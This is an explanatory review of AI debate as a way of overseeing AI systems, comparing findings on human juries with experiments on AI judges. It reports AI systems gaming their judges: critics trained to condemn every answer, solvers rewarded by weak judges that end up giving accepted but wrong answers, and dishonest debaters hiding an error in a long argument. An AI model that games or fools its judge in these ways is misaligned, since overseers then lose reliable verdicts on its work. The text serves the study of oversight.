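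There is very little human evidence on groups judging debates. It all comes from one set of experiments on ten topics, with 72 groups that never met and somewhere between 32 and 63 short online chats. If three judges are about 4 points more accurate than one, an experiment with separate samples would need roughly 2,100 single judges and 2,100 groups of three to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

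## Which human findings carry over to debate as a way of overseeing AI?

Developers could use AI debate to help a person judge a particular answer, as in the experiments with human judges. They could also use it to train AI systems, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. During training, a system answers many questions, a judge scores the answers, and the system learns to give more answers like those that scored well. People are too slow to score them all, so researchers usually use another AI model as the judge, often a weaker one to imitate a person overseeing a system that knows more.

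The human findings suggest what to expect from both human and AI judges, but AI judges may not make the same mistakes as people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments with people because debate's success depends partly on how people reason. Most later tests have used AI judges instead.

### Does the judge check the reasons?

Boudreau and McCubbins's student judges gained little from two experts' bare answers and much more from reasons they could check. A critic should therefore help an AI judge only if it has knowledge the judge lacks and can show that it is correct. Elasky and colleagues found roughly this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison,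 the judge also evaluated answers after seeing only the proposer's argument. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could not help just by quoting hidden text.

Adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken and treated the disagreement itself as evidence. Jurors make a similar mistake when they lose trust in both experts simply because the experts disagree. Since these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

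Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a second round did not help Parrish and colleagues' human judges either.

### Do critics make a judge doubt everything?

Levett and Kovera's mock jurors trusted both sound and flawed testimony less after hearing an opposing expert. A critic could affect an AI judge in the same way, so researchers need to measure how often the judge accepts right answers as well as how often it rejects wrong ones. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers the judge rejected stayed about the same. This looks like sensitization, meaning that the judge got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their critic could agree with a good answer,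 which an opposing lawyer rarely does.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained a critic on competition mathematics problems and rewarded it only when the judge rejected the proposed answer. Over training, the critic learned to condemn every answer harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, a pattern that resembled general skepticism.

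Surprisingly, the proposer's answers kept getting more accurate. Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still gained by giving its best answer, even if the judge would probably reject it.

| Judge's behaviour (invented numbers) | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 90% | 40% |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 60% | 10% |
| Advantage of a right answer | 30 points | 30 points |
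| Correct verdicts if 80% of answers are right | 80% | 50% |

Right answers keep the same advantage throughout training, so training continues to favour them. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would be much worse off by the end. Debate could therefore work for training a system but not for checking its answers. This result is preliminary because Wells and colleagues presented only one set of training runs.

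Their critic also had the last word, which may have given it an advantage. Speaking last may also help the side opposing the motion at the Soho Forum. Carro and colleagues had their AI debaters speak simultaneously because earlier research had found that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. Wells and colleagues also suggest simultaneous final statements, or a penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious.

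### Do the gains shrink on hard questions?

In the mathematics experiments, reasons helped students on easy problems but not on hard ones. The AI results suggest that whether arguments help a judge depends on how hard an objection is to check, rather than how hard the question is to answer. Elasky and colleagues tested two pairings on logic puzzles. The judges could solve only 12.5 and 28.8 percent of the puzzles alone, but a critic improved their scores by 14 and 15.7 points. A judge who can't find the rule behind a puzzle may still see that a proposed answer conflicts with one of the examples. The judges could solve more than half of the programming problems, yet the critic helped in only one of three pairings.

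*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on their science and technology questions. Debate raised accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model.

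Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that a judge's performance in debates improved with its general ability. Elasky and colleagues note that debate outperformed the study's three other oversight methods at the same gap in ability, but that every method became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Can debate correct an AI judge's mistaken beliefs?

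Debate only partly corrected people's false beliefs in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold such beliefs.

| AI judge instructed to hold a false belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Two of these three model judges became less accurate, while the human judges did not. But the instructions told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize a strong argument, so these results are poor evidence about how people with mistaken beliefs would respond.

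### What if people already trust the system?

Someone overseeing an AI system may start with a belief about it, such as that it is usually right. That belief could produce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with people who knew that an AI model was right most of the time, but not always.

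In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking with it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

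The model's high accuracy makes an overall gain hard to achieve. If hearing both sides raised people's accuracy by 12 points on the quarter of questions that the model gets wrong, a 4-point loss on the other three-quarters would cancel the gain. A method that makes people a little more doubtful in general could easily cause a loss that large.

In the second study, participants could check the model's long answers by searching online, and some also had the model's guidance on how to check them. After searching, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Checking doesn't help much if people mainly find or notice evidence for the answer they already have.

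Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and others (2022) in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have used their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model can't, so it will become less useful as models improve.

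### How do AI debaters differ from human advocates?

Some problems with human advocates are easier to solve in AI debate. Peters found that doctors' lawyers and experts were better than patients' at persuading malpractice juries, whereas an AI debate can use two copies of the same model. Researchers can assign the sides at random and repeat each debate with the arguments in the opposite order, as Carro and colleagues did. They can require quotations that software checks against the source. A judge can also question an AI debater for as long as necessary, while a juror has little or no chance to question an expert.

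These advantages have limits. Two equally skilled debaters may still have unequal tasks if the false answer is easier to defend, and two copies of one model may miss the same flaw. Random assignment also makes one debater argue for an answer it would not have chosen. Carro, Mester and colleagues found that models are less persuasive in that position (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025). This could favor the true answer in current experiments, because a debater that knows its assigned answer is false argues for it less well. But training a model to win from either side could remove this effect.

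Judges can practise too. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the research by Michael and colleagues, describes a plan to train human judges on many questions with known answers and then have them judge harder ones. If one debater argued much better but had not fully established the answer, the judge could still report 50 percent confidence in each side instead of declaring a winner. The aim is for judges to be right whenever they are confident, even if many debates end without a confident verdict.

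After months of practice with debates, judges in that project were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7 percent of questions. The speaker worried most that people may have blind spots that training cannot remove, and that researchers know little about how common these are.

### What happens when a system trains against its judge?

Even a small weakness in the judge could matter a great deal in training. An AI system may face the same judge thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever wins, including arguments that work only because the judge makes a particular mistake. This is one form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. None of the human audiences and juries in these studies has faced debaters trained this way. A trial lawyer sees a limited number of verdicts, usually from a different jury each time.

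Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured judge hacking in an experiment that did not involve debate. Small language models answered school mathematics problems, and an AI judge scored their answers without seeing the correct ones. The table shows how the smallest model did on 200 new problems before training and after 150 training steps, during which the judge scored 9,600 answers.

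| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest judges, the model ended up giving wrong answers almost every time, and the judges almost always accepted them. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the model's accuracy was 32 percent after the same amount of training, so the steep falls in accuracy came from the judges' errors. The strongest judge was much harder to fool, but it still accepted a larger model's solution that was sound except for the final step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

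Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges that best told right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled least. Twelve combinations were too few for Wang to establish whether a judge's own quality matters more than its distance from the model it judges.

### Can a critic protect the judge?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested debate by generating many answers and choosing the ones a judge liked best, instead of training a model, which would have taken more compute. On programming problems, stronger selection for the judge's approval made the chosen answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. On problems requiring formal proofs, however, a reply lowered accuracy. The main analysis covered only 28 questions.

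Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested full training with debate at Google DeepMind. One model learned to play both a solver, which answered difficult mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Each role's reward was its share of the verdicts, so if six favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver without a critic and another using the correct answers.

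| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The 2-point difference is small, and the researchers overstated its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

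The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Lasting accuracy would be far more useful to developers than a brief peak, because on questions with no known answers they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

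Debate training also taught the solver to ignore the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers, because solving the problems was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since a system that has learned to deceive habitually might behave differently.

In early experiments that did not limit how much the critic could write, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

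In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made slow progress in learning to convince the judge of the right verdict. Honest experts facing a lay judge have the same difficulty.

The two projects got different results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that optimizing the critic added little, but Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic gave no improvement over the judge alone. Full training puts much more pressure on the judge than choosing among a few answers does, which may explain the difference. Both projects used questions with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when the question involves values or has no clear answer.

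### Are some truths too long to defend?

Better training may not be enough if the truth is harder to argue for than a falsehood. The climate scientists in New York complained that they could not answer every misleading point in the time available. Critics of AI debate argue more generally that a true answer often needs a longer explanation than a simple, attractive error, and that every extra step gives an opponent something else to attack.

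Suppose each sound step in an explanation has an independent 2 percent chance of being one that a skilled opponent can persuade the judge to reject. The chance that an explanation with *n* sound steps contains at least one such step is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 5 steps and 64 percent for 50. An opponent who knows the judge well could find that step and argue only about it.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is a serious problem for defenders of debate who reply that an argument for a false conclusion must contain a mistake somewhere, and that the honest debater only has to find it and show it to the judge.

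For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps, only one of them wrong. An honest opponent with time to check 20 steps chosen at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding the error, so the dishonest debater usually wins if the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake. Rejecting all long arguments would be general skepticism again, because true conclusions that need them would also lose. *Debate Update* offered no solution to this "obfuscated argument" problem and suggested that it might be an important limit on debate.

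In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a partial answer. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then disputes one of the estimates, and the process repeats on that smaller claim until the debaters reach something the judge can check. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without finding its hidden error.

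*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes the theoretical result that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent. Roughly, stability means that tiny changes in the probability estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that depends on 1,000 independent steps all being true is not stable. It has a 37 percent chance of being right if each step is 99.9 percent likely, but a 90 percent chance if each is 99.99 percent likely, and few judges or debaters could tell those two estimates apart. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a true claim if every available argument for it is this fragile.

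The format may also be hard to use in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version with trained AI agents, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They report that the incentives still went wrong, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Michael and colleagues accept that some debates may end in a stalemate because both sides' best arguments are too complicated for the judge. A judge who then reports 50 percent confidence avoids being fooled, but the debaters learn nothing about which answer was better.
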